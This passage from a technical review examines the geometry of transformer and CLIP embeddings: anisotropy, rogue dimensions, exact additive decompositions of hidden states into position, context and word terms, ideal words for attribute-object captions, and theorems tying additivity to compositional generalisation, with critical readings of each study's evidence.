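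Machina and Mercer (2024) argued the opposite in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, using the larger models of the open Pythia family as isotropic counterexamples. These refute the claim that anisotropy is strictly inherent to transformers, but Godey and colleagues had already found a nearly isotropic image transformer and concluded that anisotropy affects transformers "almost systematically". Both papers are consistent with anisotropy being a strong tendency that training can avoid.

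Centring leaves uneven variance in place, and more recent work looks at how training produces it. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) propose a feedback loop in which frequent tokens stay close to a centre, where their vectors vary mainly along a few directions. A layer's weight updates are products of its inputs and its errors, so the weights learn mostly along those directions, and later layers come to rely on them. In ten models, the researchers took the directions in which hidden states varied most early in training and compared their share of the gradient with that of an equal number of other directions. At the input to the last layer of EuroBERT-610m, the share per direction was 20.6 times that of the other directions early in training and 1.6 times late in training.

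Part of that result follows from the form of the gradient, which has the centred hidden states as a factor, so directions in which those states vary more tend to receive more of the gradient. The test supports the claim that uneven inputs lead to uneven updates, but it is weaker evidence that this loop created the unevenness.

Training settings also affect the geometry of a model's weights. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models and studied the unembedding matrix, which turns the final hidden state into scores for the next token. Larger batches spread this matrix's singular values more evenly, while weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights) concentrated them. The geometry of the last layer's hidden states changed little between settings, so the finding may not carry over to contextual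 embeddings.

### Whether anisotropy is noise or information

Anisotropy interferes with raw cosines, but it need not harm the model. In experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues, the best models often had an evenly spread unembedding matrix, but so did some poor ones, and no geometric measure reliably predicted performance. A 14-million-parameter Pythia model got worse late in training as its matrix became more uneven. The researchers also trained a similar model, and in one run its matrix was more uneven than Pythia's, but the model did not get worse.

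Uneven variance can also contain information about the answer to a question. In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and examined the last token's hidden state. They measured isotropy with IsoScore, which is 1 when centred vectors vary equally in all directions and near 0 when a few directions dominate. The score peaked in the middle or later layers and then dropped sharply, and the hidden states separated into clusters by answer at the drop. On one set of science questions, reading Qwen3-8B's answer directly from the hidden state gave 33% accuracy before the drop and 96% after it. Larger drops went with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.84 between the change in log isotropy and accuracy).

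When Coskun and colleagues raised isotropy at the layer after the drop, accuracy fell significantly. The intervention also broke up the clusters, so the result doesn't show that low isotropy matters apart from the clusters. Still, it is a reason not to remove large components by default. The averages of four answer clusters differ along at most three directions. The rule of removing one component per hundred dimensions would remove about 41 components from a model with 4,096 dimensions. If those components were computed from these same prompts, the answer directions would probably be among them.

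Evidence on single coordinates conflicts. Timkey and van Schijndel set rogue dimensions to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet and found that the predictions barely changed. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) set one coordinate to zero in every layer and tested the models on exam questions in 57 subjects. When they removed the coordinate whose removal lowered accuracy most in each subject, Qwen-3-8B's average accuracy fell from 73% to 22%, slightly below chance.

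Choosing the worst of thousands of coordinates after seeing the scores exaggerates the effect, especially with 50 test questions per subject. But when Roh and colleagues chose the coordinate by its average size on separate questions, removing it lowered scores by 11 points on average. The two studies may be compatible, since a coordinate that hardly affects the final prediction step can still matter to earlier layers. The damage may also have little to do with meaning. In one biology prompt, the largest coordinate in Gemma-2-2B averaged 2,048 on the start-of-text marker and at most 324 on any other token, so removing it mainly alters the first token's vector.

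Other large coordinates do vary with the subject of the text. In Gemma-2-2B, coordinates 682 and 1261 took extreme values much more often on biology questions than on mathematics questions, and the reverse was true of coordinates 987 and 1046. If an experiment compared the same words in biology and mathematics contexts, part of the context shift would be in these four coordinates, and removing them as rogue dimensions would remove that part of the shift.

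## Splitting hidden states into position, context and a remainder

Centring splits a hidden state into a mean and a deviation, and researchers have split it further in several ways. Some methods use the model's architecture to write the hidden state as a sum of contributions from each component or input token. Others average over many texts to write it as a sum of average effects plus a remainder. Both kinds of sum are exact whether or not the effects of context add as vectors.

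### Sums that follow from the architecture

A transformer layer updates a token's vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update, and the model adds it to the running total, which researchers call the residual stream. In a GPT-type model with n layers, the total is

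h = x + a₁ + f₁ + a₂ + f₂ + ... + aₙ + fₙ

where x is the token's starting vector, and a and f are the attention and feed-forward updates of each layer.

BERT also normalises the total after every addition. It subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant and adds another. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, carried this rescaling through all the layers and sorted the result into four terms:

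h = input + feed-forward + attention + bias

The input term is the static vector of the word and its position, rescaled by every later normalisation. The bias term contains the constants the model adds to every token and the shifts from normalisation. The sum of the four terms matched BERT's hidden states to within 0.0000001 per coordinate.

Mickus and colleagues defined a term's share as its dot product with the whole vector, divided by the whole vector's squared length, so the four shares add up to one. They measured these shares on about 900,000 tokens from European Parliament debates. The input term dominated at first but fell to 4.5% by the last layer. Attention never averaged more than 30%, while the feed-forward term had 40% or more in most layers. The bias term was the largest in layer 11 and made up 23% of the final output. They suggest it causes part of BERT's anisotropy, since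 it pushes every token towards the same region.

Hidden states can also be split by the input token that each part came from. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, wrote each hidden state of a GPT-type model as one vector per input token, plus a bias term. The feed-forward network makes this difficult because it applies a curved function to its inputs, and applying a curved function to a sum differs from applying it to each part and adding the results. Oh and Schuler replaced the curve with its tangent at the point that the full hidden state reaches. The tangent touches the curve there, so the vectors and the bias term add up exactly to the hidden state for that text.

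### Why an exact sum need not be compositional

A sum of this kind exists for any text, but its terms may change whenever the text does. Take "bank" and "branch" at the end of the river and account sentences again. Suppose that attention adds the vector of one earlier word, multiplied by a weight. "River" supplies (0, 10) and "account" supplies (10, 0). "Bank" gives "river" a weight of 0.8, "branch" gives it only 0.2, and both give "account" a weight of 0.5. With x and y for the starting vectors of "bank" and "branch", the hidden states are:

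| Word | River sentence | Account sentence |
|---|---|---|
| bank | x + (0, 8) | x + (5, 0) |
| branch | y + (0, 2) | y + (5, 0) |

The additive model fails here because the context shift is (5, −8) for "bank" and (5, −2) for "branch", which gives a double difference of (0, 6). If every cell were an exact sum of one part from the word and one from the sentence, the two shifts would be equal. The contribution of "river" depends on which word attends to it.

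The attention weights, the standard deviations used in normalisation and the slopes of the tangents all depend on the full hidden state. Oh and Schuler compute them from the complete text and hold them fixed while dividing up the total. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that their equation "does not fully disentangle computations". They also tested whether BERT's feed-forward networks are close to linear. If they were, the output for a sum of inputs would be roughly the sum of the outputs for each input. The best linear map from input to output left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

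Subtracting a token's contribution is therefore different from deleting the token. Oh and Schuler subtract it from the model's scores for the next word and measure how far the correct word's log probability falls. This fall is a useful measure of the token's importance. In a model with 125 million parameters, the earlier words that produced the largest falls were syntactically linked to the next word 56% of the time, against 29% for random words from the same sentence. But the remaining contributions still use attention weights from the complete text. If the token were absent, its share of the attention would go to other tokens, and their contributions would change too.

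The terms can also be hard to interpret separately. Mickus and colleagues gave parts of the sum to BERT's output layer, which has to identify a word that is usually hidden. The layer was right 1.4% of the time with the feed-forward term alone, 4.4% with the bias term alone and 48.8% with both. A newly trained classifier got 53.8% from the feed-forward term alone, so most of the information was in that term, but BERT's output layer could not use it without the bias.

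### Whether the terms say anything about performance

Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, tested whether splits like these help explain how well a model works. They trained six models to translate into English. Three used the same Russian data with different random starting weights, and the others used wider sets of languages. They split the hidden states both by component and by source, and measured each term's length relative to the whole vector and its cosine with that vector.

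Changes in these numbers during training often correlated with changes in translation quality over the whole test set, but how strongly varied between runs. For the cosine of the bias term, the absolute rank correlation with a standard quality score was about 0.10 in one Russian model and 0.41 in another. Correlations for individual sentences were often much lower. The averages also changed almost identically during training (rank correlations above 0.986) whether the model received the correct translation word by word or had to search for its own, although Mickus and Vázquez had expected the two tasks to give different results.

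Models trained on the same data did not reliably have similar geometry either. When hidden states were split by source, the three Russian models were not significantly more alike than other pairs (p-values from 0.22 to 0.50), and the split by component gave mixed results. Only 3 of the 15 pairs consist of two Russian models, so the test could easily miss a modest similarity. The comparison also reduces each term to two numbers, which discards most of the information in a long vector. Still, the differences between runs are a good reason not to treat the shares from one BERT model as typical of transformers.

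### Song and Zhong's averages

Song and Zhong's split needs no knowledge of the model's components. Song and Zhong fed thousands of texts of equal length to a trained model, 512 tokens each for the larger models, and arranged the hidden states of a layer in a grid with one row per text and one column per position. For text c and position t, they write

h(c, t) = mean + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

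This is the same additive model, fitted by two-way analysis of variance with position and text as the factors. The position vector pos(t) is the average hidden state at position t over all texts, minus the overall mean, and the context vector ctx(c) is the average over all positions in text c, minus the overall mean. The residual is what remains of a hidden state after subtracting the overall mean and these two vectors.

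On a grid of 6,400 texts and 512 positions, position and context vectors would capture only 0.2% of the variance in pure noise, so capturing a large share of the variance in real hidden states would be meaningful. But each text has only one token at each position, so the remainder mixes any interaction between position and text with the effect of that particular token.

Song and Zhong applied the split to four pretrained models released between 2018 and 2023. They dropped each text's first token, which attracts so much attention that it distorts the results. The values below are averages over layers.

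| Model and texts | Directions in position vectors | Cosine of contexts, different documents | Cosine of contexts, same document | Cosine of position and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, web pages | 11.4 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.051 |
| BERT, web pages | 12.5 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.046 |
| BLOOM, web pages | 10.2 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.158 |
| Llama 2, web pages | 9.4 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.190 |
| Llama 2, WikiText | 8.7 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.316 |

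The position vectors have by far the most regular structure. They vary in about 9 to 13 directions, although the hidden states have between 768 and 4,096 coordinates. Neighbouring positions have similar vectors, and plotting them along their two main directions often gives a smooth spiral. The pattern persisted when Song and Zhong fed BLOOM random tokens, so it does not depend on sensible input text. However, a small transformer trained only on addition problems had position vectors with abrupt jumps, so the training data does affect the pattern.

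GPT-2 and BERT add a learned position vector to each token's embedding at the input. BLOOM and Llama 2 use position only when they compute attention, so their input vectors contain no position information. Their later layers still had position vectors with the same kind of smooth structure, which must have come from attention.

### Topic clusters without any context effect

The context vectors formed clusters by document, and Song and Zhong conclude that these vectors represent topics. That seems right, but the clustering is weaker evidence for additive context than it may appear, because it would also occur in a model where context never changed any word's vector. In a model with only static word vectors and no layers, a text's context vector would be the average of its words' vectors minus the overall mean. Texts about football and chemistry use different words, so their averages would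 differ, and the context vectors would still cluster by topic.

Like one vector per sentence, one context vector per text represents context only crudely in GPT-2, BLOOM and Llama 2, because the average includes text that comes after a token and can't affect that token's hidden state.

### Near-right angles

In GPT-2, the cosine between position and context vectors averaged only 0.051 on web pages. Song and Zhong take such low values to mean that the two factors are decoupled. But the low average is partly automatic, because the position vectors sum to zero, and so do the context vectors, which makes the average dot product over all pairs zero for any data. The cosines are therefore informative only if their signs are ignored, as in Song and Zhong's formula. Even then, GPT-2's value is close to what unrelated vectors would give. Unrelated random vectors with 768 coordinates have an average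 absolute cosine of about 0.03, and Song and Zhong give a random baseline of about 0.1, possibly because their formula uses the largest cosine rather than the average.

Llama 2's 0.316 on WikiText is well above either baseline, but it may have little to do with position and topic. Context vectors from different documents had an average cosine of 0.47 in this case. Since the context vectors sum to zero, most can point in similar directions only if a few very long ones point the opposite way. The position vectors also lay almost on a single line in most layers. A few tokens could produce both patterns if they had enormous values in one or two coordinates, like the rogue dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel found. Song and Zhong's formulas centre the hidden states but do not rescale the coordinates, so such tokens would dominate the averages.

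Whether the vectors for two factors are perpendicular doesn't show whether the factors add, because vectors pointing the same way can add exactly and perpendicular ones can leave a large residual. Perpendicular vectors do allow researchers, or later layers, to extract one factor without picking up the other.

There is some evidence that GPT-2 uses position separately from the rest of the hidden state. An attention score is a product of one token's query and another's key, so splitting each hidden state into a position part and everything else splits the score exactly into four products. In the example heads that Song and Zhong show, a single product usually explains the attention pattern. Attention to neighbouring tokens comes mainly from the position parts, and attention to earlier copies of the same token comes mainly from the other parts. These are selected heads, but the result concerns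 how the model uses the vectors, not only how they are arranged. It supports a separation between position and everything else, but does not show that word and context are separate.

### Where the word goes

Song and Zhong's equation has no term for the word itself, so the size of its residual doesn't show whether the effects of context are additive. In GPT-2's input layer, every vector is by design the sum of a word vector and a position vector, so an additive model with those two factors fits perfectly. But Song and Zhong's split puts the text's average word vector into the context vector and each word's difference from that average into the residual, which makes the residual large. In higher layers, the residual could be small even if context shifted each word differently, as long as those shifts were small compared with the position vectors.

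*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) reuses the method on newer models with only three terms: a mean, a position vector and a "semantic vector" that contains everything else. These terms are enough for studying position, but the semantic vector includes any interaction, so the sum is exact no matter how word and context combine.

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) use the mean hidden state of each token type, such as every occurrence of "October", as the word's component and treat the rest as a contribution from context. To predict how these means change from layer to layer, they replaced each head's attention with its average over a large body of text. This method reproduced the changes in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, using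 only the input vectors as a starting point and no fitted parameters.

Adler and colleagues also replaced the attention heads in partly trained Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, this did not change the loss on real text, so the heads' contributions hardly depended on the particular context in ways that mattered for prediction. The original and modified models diverged around the time the models learned to copy patterns from earlier in the text. The context-dependence that stops the exact sums from being compositional therefore seems to develop during training.

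Part of a head's deviation from its average carries over from one prompt to another, though. Adler and colleagues averaged these deviations over prompts for the same task and added the result to the model's hidden states on other prompts. The added vectors made the model carry out the task about as well as vectors from heads that a much slower causal method had selected. The shared part could still be a small fraction of the deviation, since the vector only has to push the model towards the right task.

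### How large the remainder is

Song and Zhong say that their residual is "not negligible" and contains information about individual tokens, but they give no size. Their tables do include a relative norm for the position vectors, which averages 0.84 for GPT-2 on web pages and 0.14 for Llama 2. It is tempting to read these as shares of the hidden states, but the relative norm compares only the largest spread of the position vectors along any one direction with the largest spread of all the centred hidden states. The share of total variance that position explains is

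share = (relative norm)² × (stable rank of position vectors) / (stable rank of hidden states)

The stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the main direction. In GPT-2's layer 6, the relative norm is 0.981 and the stable rank of the position vectors is 1.88, so position's share of the variance is 1.8 divided by the stable rank of the hidden states. Song and Zhong do not report the hidden states' stable rank. If it were 3, position would explain 60% of the variance, and if it were 20, only 9%.

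Yan and colleagues measure a remainder in their small transformers as the share of variance that the task and current token together leave unexplained. It falls as the text gets longer and is smaller in later layers. But the explained share includes any interaction between task and token, so a small remainder does not mean that their effects add.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured the interaction between a word and its grammatical class in language models, as with "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb. From 41,095 English sentences, they took 78 word forms that occur at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb, and 49 nouns that occur at least ten times as a subject and ten times as an object. They averaged the hidden states of each word in each class, then split these averages into a mean, a word vector, a class vector and an interaction.

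An average over 15 or 20 sentences still contains a lot of noise from those particular sentences, which could be mistaken for interaction. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the occurrences into two halves, estimated each term separately in both, and used the dot product of the two estimates to measure the term's size. Noise that differs between the halves cancels on average. They applied this method to three Pythia models and three BabyLM models, which were trained on a small amount of text of the kind available to children. The table gives shares of the variance in individual hidden states at the last layer.

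| Model | Classes | Word | Class | Interaction | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | noun, verb | 36% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 56% |
| BabyLM 1.3B | noun, verb | 26% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 70% |
| Pythia 1.4B | noun, verb | 19% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 72% |
| BabyLM 1.3B | subject, object | 26% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Pythia 1.4B | subject, object | 25% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 70% |

Additivity depends on the size of the interaction relative to the class vector, and both are small in this table. Together they make up the average change in a word's vector when it switches class. The class vector accounts for only about 25% to 42% of that change for nouns and verbs, depending on the model, and about 37% to 52% for subjects and objects. If every word moved in an unrelated direction, the figures would be 1% to 2%. So words do share a shift from noun to verb, but more than half of the change is specific to the word.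 If all the shifts had the same length, the cosine between two words' shifts would be roughly 0.25 to 0.4.

This depends little on how the coordinates are weighted. Houghton and colleagues rescaled each coordinate by its standard deviation, but in Pythia 1.4B the interaction's share of the split averages for nouns and verbs was 24% with or without rescaling. The word-specific part also helps distinguish noun uses from verb uses. After they removed the shared noun–verb direction from Pythia 1.4B's hidden states, a classifier trained separately for each word could still tell the two uses apart with 94% accuracy, compared with 50% when the labels were shuffled.

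Some of the interaction may come from the architecture. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages, some of which combined word and class purely by addition. Even with these languages, networks with a curved activation function often developed an interaction, though at the widest layer it typically made up only about 0.6% of the split averages. In the language models, the interaction made up 10% to 25% for nouns and verbs, so the architecture probably explains only a small part of it.

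Differences in meaning are a more serious complication. The noun "park" and the verb "park" differ in meaning as well as grammar, and no single vector for "verb" could capture the difference in meaning. The noun uses of two words also come from different sentences, which may differ systematically. Houghton and colleagues tried to predict the interaction from the hidden state of the preceding token and could account for only a small fraction of it. But they used a linear map, so nonlinear effects of the sentence could remain.

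The particular sentence accounts for the largest share in every row, 56% to 72%. As with Ethayarajh's sentences, it is impossible to tell from ordinary text how much of this share comes from a shared context vector and how much from interaction.

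## Ideal words: sums for attribute and object in vision-language models

Different words rarely appear in the same contexts in ordinary text, but researchers can write texts in which they do. Trager and colleagues combined every attribute in one list with every object in another to make captions such as "a photo of a red car" and "a photo of a blue house". The two factors are the attribute and the object, and each serves as context for the other.

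They embedded the captions with CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for text and one for images, and each turns its whole input into a single vector. Training makes the dot product of these vectors high for an image and its own caption, and low for mismatched pairs. To label a new image, software picks the candidate caption whose vector has the highest dot product with the image's vector.

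### Decomposable sets

Take the six captions that combine {blue, red, green} with {bike, house}. By the lemma about shared components, their embeddings are decomposable exactly when

green bike − red bike = green house − red house

and likewise for every other pair of colours. To see why this is enough to make them sums, start from "red bike" and change one component at a time. "Green house" is "red bike" plus the change from red to green plus the change from bike to house. Neither change depends on the other component, so the result is a sum.

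Few sets of vectors meet this condition. Six linearly independent vectors span six dimensions, but a decomposable set on a 3-by-2 grid spans at most 1 + (3 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 4. For a grid of 245 objects and 115 adjectives, the limit is 359 dimensions, less than half of the 768 in the CLIP model that Trager and colleagues used.

With the colour vectors and the object vectors each centred to sum to zero, the parts are unique:

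u(green house) = u₀ + u_green + u_house

Averaging all six embeddings leaves only u₀, and averaging the two green ones leaves u₀ + u_green, so

u_green = ½ [u(green bike) + u(green house)] − u₀

Trager and colleagues call these vectors ideal words. When the embeddings are not exact sums, these averages still give the smallest total squared error. At the minimum, the errors for the green captions must sum to zero, which happens exactly when u₀ + u_green is the average of those captions' embeddings. If the captions have unequal weights, the averages become weighted averages.

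### The case of "green house"

An ideal word differs from the embedding of the word itself. The encoder's embedding of "green" depends only on that text, whereas u_green depends on how "green" changes the embeddings of the captions in the grid and on which other colours the grid includes.

Trager and colleagues illustrated the difference with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a program that generates images from an encoded prompt. In the prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" shifted the meaning of "green" towards greenhouses. They then computed ideal words from five colours and four objects, and the sum of the ideal words for "green" and "house" produced images of green-coloured houses. When they computed "green" from the house captions alone and amplified it, the images became more like greenhouses.

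Averaging dilutes the special meaning without removing it. Suppose that every caption is an exact sum except "green house", which has an extra vector e for the greenhouse sense. On a grid of n colours and m objects, the fitted sum for "green house" still contains (n + m − 1)/(nm) of e, which is two thirds on the three-by-two grid and 40% on the five-by-four grid. On the larger grid, the fitted vector for every other green object also picks up 20% of e.

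Ideal words also transferred between grids to some extent. Colours from one grid worked with objects from another, though the researchers had to double the object's vector to keep it centred in the image. Adding a third factor worked for "on the beach" and "on a street" but failed for "underwater" and "in a volcano". The evidence is a small number of pictures judged by eye.

### Why a log-linear model favours sums

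CLIP treats the dot product of a caption vector u and an image vector v as a log probability, up to a constant. For any image, the double difference of four captions therefore has a direct meaning:

[u(green house) − u(red house) − u(green bike) + u(red bike)] · v = log [ p(green house) p(red bike) / ( p(red house) p(green bike) ) ]

where every p is the model's probability for that caption given the image. The right-hand side is zero for every choice of two colours and two objects exactly when colour and object are independent given the image. If the embeddings are decomposable, the double difference is zero and independence follows. If independence holds for every image, the double difference has a zero dot product with every image vector. When the image vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector has this property.

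The main theorem of Trager and colleagues is that text embeddings are decomposable if and only if the factors are conditionally independent given any image, under the model's own probabilities. The theorem therefore constrains what a decomposable encoder predicts, not how colours and objects occur together in the world.

For a photo of one object, treating attribute and object as independent is a reasonable approximation, since the evidence that something is green has little to do with the evidence that it is a house. But for a photo of a red house beside a green bike, "red house" and "green bike" should both be likely, and "green house" and "red bike" should not. With a decomposable text encoder, no image vector can produce these probabilities.

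Independence is also a stronger condition than classification needs. It is enough that the most likely colour for an image is the same whichever object the caption names, and that the most likely object is the same whichever colour it names. A colour that scores highest with every object also scores highest on average, so the additive approximation gives the same top caption as the original embeddings. An encoder could meet this weaker condition, which the researchers call mode-disentanglement, and still be far from additive.

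A stricter condition, order-disentanglement, is that the ranking of colours is the same for every object and the ranking of objects is the same for every colour. If this held for image vectors in every direction, the text embeddings would have to be exact sums. "Green" would score higher than "red" for a house whenever it did for a bike, so the two shifts from red to green would have dot products of the same sign with every vector, which is possible only if the shifts are parallel. The shifts from bike to house would be parallel for the same reason, so the four embeddings would form a parallelogram. Real images do not fill every direction, so this is a reason to expect only approximate sums.

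### Classification with ideal words

Trager and colleagues tested ideal words on two sets of labelled photos. MIT-States has 245 objects and 115 adjectives, or 28,175 possible pairs, and UT Zappos has 12 types of shoe and 16 attributes, or 192 pairs. They compared three kinds of candidate vector: the embeddings of full captions ("an image of a [attribute] [object]"), the embeddings of separate captions for the attribute and the object ("real words"), and ideal words, computed by averaging the embeddings of the full captions.

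| Candidate vectors | MIT-States: pair | Attribute | Object | UT Zappos: pair | Attribute | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full captions | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| Real words | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| Ideal words | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

Ideal words score higher than real words in every column. For MIT-States they need only 360 vectors, while full captions need 28,175. They also beat the full captions on MIT-States, even though they only approximate the caption vectors. A perfect fit would have given the same accuracy as the full captions, so the gain comes from leaving out the interaction residual, which apparently did more harm than good on this task. The accuracy therefore does not measure how nearly additive the embeddings are.

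The researchers measured the fit separately, but their figures seem inconsistent. For MIT-States with the trained encoder, they report an average squared residual of 0.23 and an average squared distance of 0.78 between two caption embeddings. That distance should be about twice the variance, so ideal words would account for only about 41% of the variance. But for UT Zappos with an untrained encoder, they report a residual of 0.10 and a distance of 0.14, and the residual of a best fit can't exceed half the average squared distance, which here is 0.07. If the figures are plain distances instead of squared ones, the share for MIT-States is about 83%.

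With an untrained encoder, whose weights are random, the embeddings of captions like "a photo of a red car" still formed roughly parallel edges when plotted, because the captions share words. For "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", which have no words in common, only the trained encoder produced this pattern. So some of the additivity in attribute–object captions comes from their shared words rather than from learned meaning. The additive fit was measurably worse for grids that included idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple".

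### Averaging out a background and swapping an item

Two further experiments used the same arithmetic to change what CLIP responds to. In Waterbirds, a set of photos of land birds and water birds, CLIP tends to classify the birds by the background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, the label is hair colour and the distracting attribute is gender. Trager and colleagues added each distracting attribute to the prompt for each label, then averaged the resulting embeddings.

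On CelebA, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 72.8% to 83.9%, and its gap to the average shrank from 14.9 points to 1.6. An earlier projection method by Chuang and colleagues (2023) achieved a gap of 10.1 points at best. On Waterbirds, the gap fell from 39.1 points to 23.3, but the earlier method did better, with a gap of 15.7.

These gains are weak evidence for additivity. If the background and bird vectors added exactly, the difference between the two bird prompts would be the same with any background, so using one fixed background in both prompts would work as well as averaging over all of them. Comparing the two would test additivity, but the reported baseline is a prompt with no background.

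The retrieval experiment comes closer to testing whether a shift carries over to a new context. DeepFashion2 contains photos of particular items of clothing, and the task is to find the photo that matches a caption such as "a person wearing [this shirt] sitting on a couch", given five example photos of the shirt. The researchers embedded the caption with the plain word "shirt" in place of "[this shirt]", subtracted the mean embedding of all shirt photos, and added the mean embedding of the five examples. This assumes that the shift from a generic shirt to a particular one is the same in every scene and the same in text as in images.

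The score was 100 times the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct photo. The method scored 37.0, compared with 17.6 for the caption alone and 28.4 for PALAVRA, which trains a new token for each item. Without the subtraction, it scored 22.1, close to the 21.7 from averaging the caption with the example photos.

The subtracted mean contains both what shirts have in common and what CLIP's image vectors have in common. Text and image vectors lie in different regions of CLIP's space, so adding an image vector to a caption also adds the offset between those regions. Subtracting the mean of all photos, instead of only shirt photos, would show how much of the 15-point gain comes from the offset alone.

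CLIP normally scales its embeddings to length one, so they lie on a sphere, but sums of ideal words generally do not. Trager and colleagues normalise the embeddings at the start and do not normalise the sums. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) builds on a newer framework, Geodesically Decomposable Embeddings, which splits image embeddings into object and attribute directions on a curved surface and recombines them for unseen attribute-object pairs.

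### When generalisation requires sums

The independence theorem links sums to a model's probabilities. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) present a later theorem that links sums to generalisation. They start from a fixed encoder and train a linear classifier for each concept, such as colour or shape, on images of only some combinations.

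Each concept has two values, so k concepts make 2ᵏ combinations. A training set may contain any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 of them, just over half. Alternatively, it may contain one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. The theorem has three requirements:

- Divisibility: the classifiers have some region of the embedding space for every combination.
- Transferability: after training on any permitted set, they classify all combinations correctly.
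- Stability: they give the same probabilities for every input, whichever permitted set they learned from.

If all three conditions hold, and the classifiers learn by gradient descent on the logistic loss, then every embedding is an exact sum of one vector per concept. The shifts for different concepts are also at right angles to each other.

The proof is easiest to follow with two concepts, colour and object. When a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin. We can scale the classifier so that the examples nearest the boundary on each side score −1 and +1. If the training images show a red bike, a red house and a green bike, the green bike is the only green example, so it must be the nearest on its side and scores +1 for colour. In other permitted sets, a different image is the only one of its colour. Stability means that the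 classifier is the same for all these sets, so all green images score +1 and all red ones −1, whatever the object. By the same reasoning, the object classifier gives every bike −1 and every house +1.

The widest-margin boundary is perpendicular to the shortest line between the two classes. With the training set above, this line starts at some point between the red bike and the red house and ends at the green bike. The object score can only fall or stay the same along the line, because it ends at a bike. If the training set is instead the red bike, the green bike and the green house, the line starts at the red bike and ends at some point between the green bike and the green house, so the object score can only rise or stay the same. Stability makes both lines the same vector, so the object score doesn't change along either, and both lines join the red bike to the green bike.

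The same argument for houses gives the same vector, so the double difference is zero. This colour shift does not change the object score, so it is also perpendicular to the object shift.

Conversely, in the same setting, the classifiers are guaranteed to generalise if embeddings are exact sums of concept vectors, with the vectors for different concepts at right angles. Uselis and colleagues also show that linear classifiers for k concepts need at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three two-valued concepts have eight combinations.

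The theorem depends heavily on its stability assumption, which is that the classifiers' probabilities never change with the training set. The researchers construct embeddings that linear classifiers label perfectly, although an additive model explains as little as 32% of the variance. An encoder can therefore support correct answers on every unseen combination without being additive, and the word "requires" in the title applies only to stable classifiers. Real classifiers are approximately stable at best. The theorem also covers retraining only for the classifiers, while developers usually train an encoder like CLIP once, on a single dataset.

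### How closely vision models comply

Uselis and colleagues measured additivity in CLIP, its relative SigLIP, and DINO, a family of models that learn from images without captions. They used image sets in which several concepts vary independently. One set, PUG-Animal, has 68 characters on 64 backgrounds in three sizes and three textures.

They found each value's vector by averaging, as with ideal words, but changed the embeddings before computing the explained variance. First they kept only the directions that linear classifiers for the concepts use, which discards other information about the images. Then they whitened the result, rotating and rescaling it so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Like standardising, this stops a dominant direction from inflating the score. In one of their made-up examples, the embedding contains no information about the second of two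 concepts, and whitening lowers the explained variance from 99% to 56%.

On this measure the additive model explained 40% to 60% of the variance in trained models and 12% to 42% in an untrained one. Noise would score far lower on such large grids, so the untrained network must pass on some additive structure from the pixels. The trained models are more additive than this baseline but far from the exact sums of the theorem. The unexplained part was spread over many directions. The researchers take this to mean that it has no structure, but an interaction that differs for every pair of values would also be spread this way.

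Models with higher scores were better at recognising concepts in unseen combinations. This held when the classifiers saw anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, and also when the researchers used CLIP's text embeddings as classifiers. This is only a correlation, so a generally better encoder could have both a higher score and better recognition without one causing the other.

The right-angle condition is closer to being met. Between vectors of different concepts, the average absolute cosine was 0.09 to 0.12 in trained models and 0.32 in the untrained one. The researchers also compare this with 0.53 to 0.55 between vectors of the same concept, but those values are high partly because of centring. After centring, the vectors of a two-valued concept always point in opposite directions, giving an absolute cosine of 1, and those of three equally spaced values always have an absolute cosine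 of 0.5.

Right angles may not be separate evidence for the theorem either. If all embeddings are normalised to length one, they lie on a sphere, and exact sums make them the corners of parallelograms. A parallelogram with its corners on a sphere must be a rectangle, so additivity implies right angles here without any assumption about generalisation.

### Two objects in one scene

The theorem applies to images with one value per concept, so it does not cover a red house beside a green bike. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, tested CLIP on scenes with two objects of different colours and shapes. When each colour and each shape had one vector, sums of these vectors explained 83% of the variance in the text embeddings of these scenes, compared with 39% for an untrained encoder. For image embeddings, the figures were 30% and 14%.

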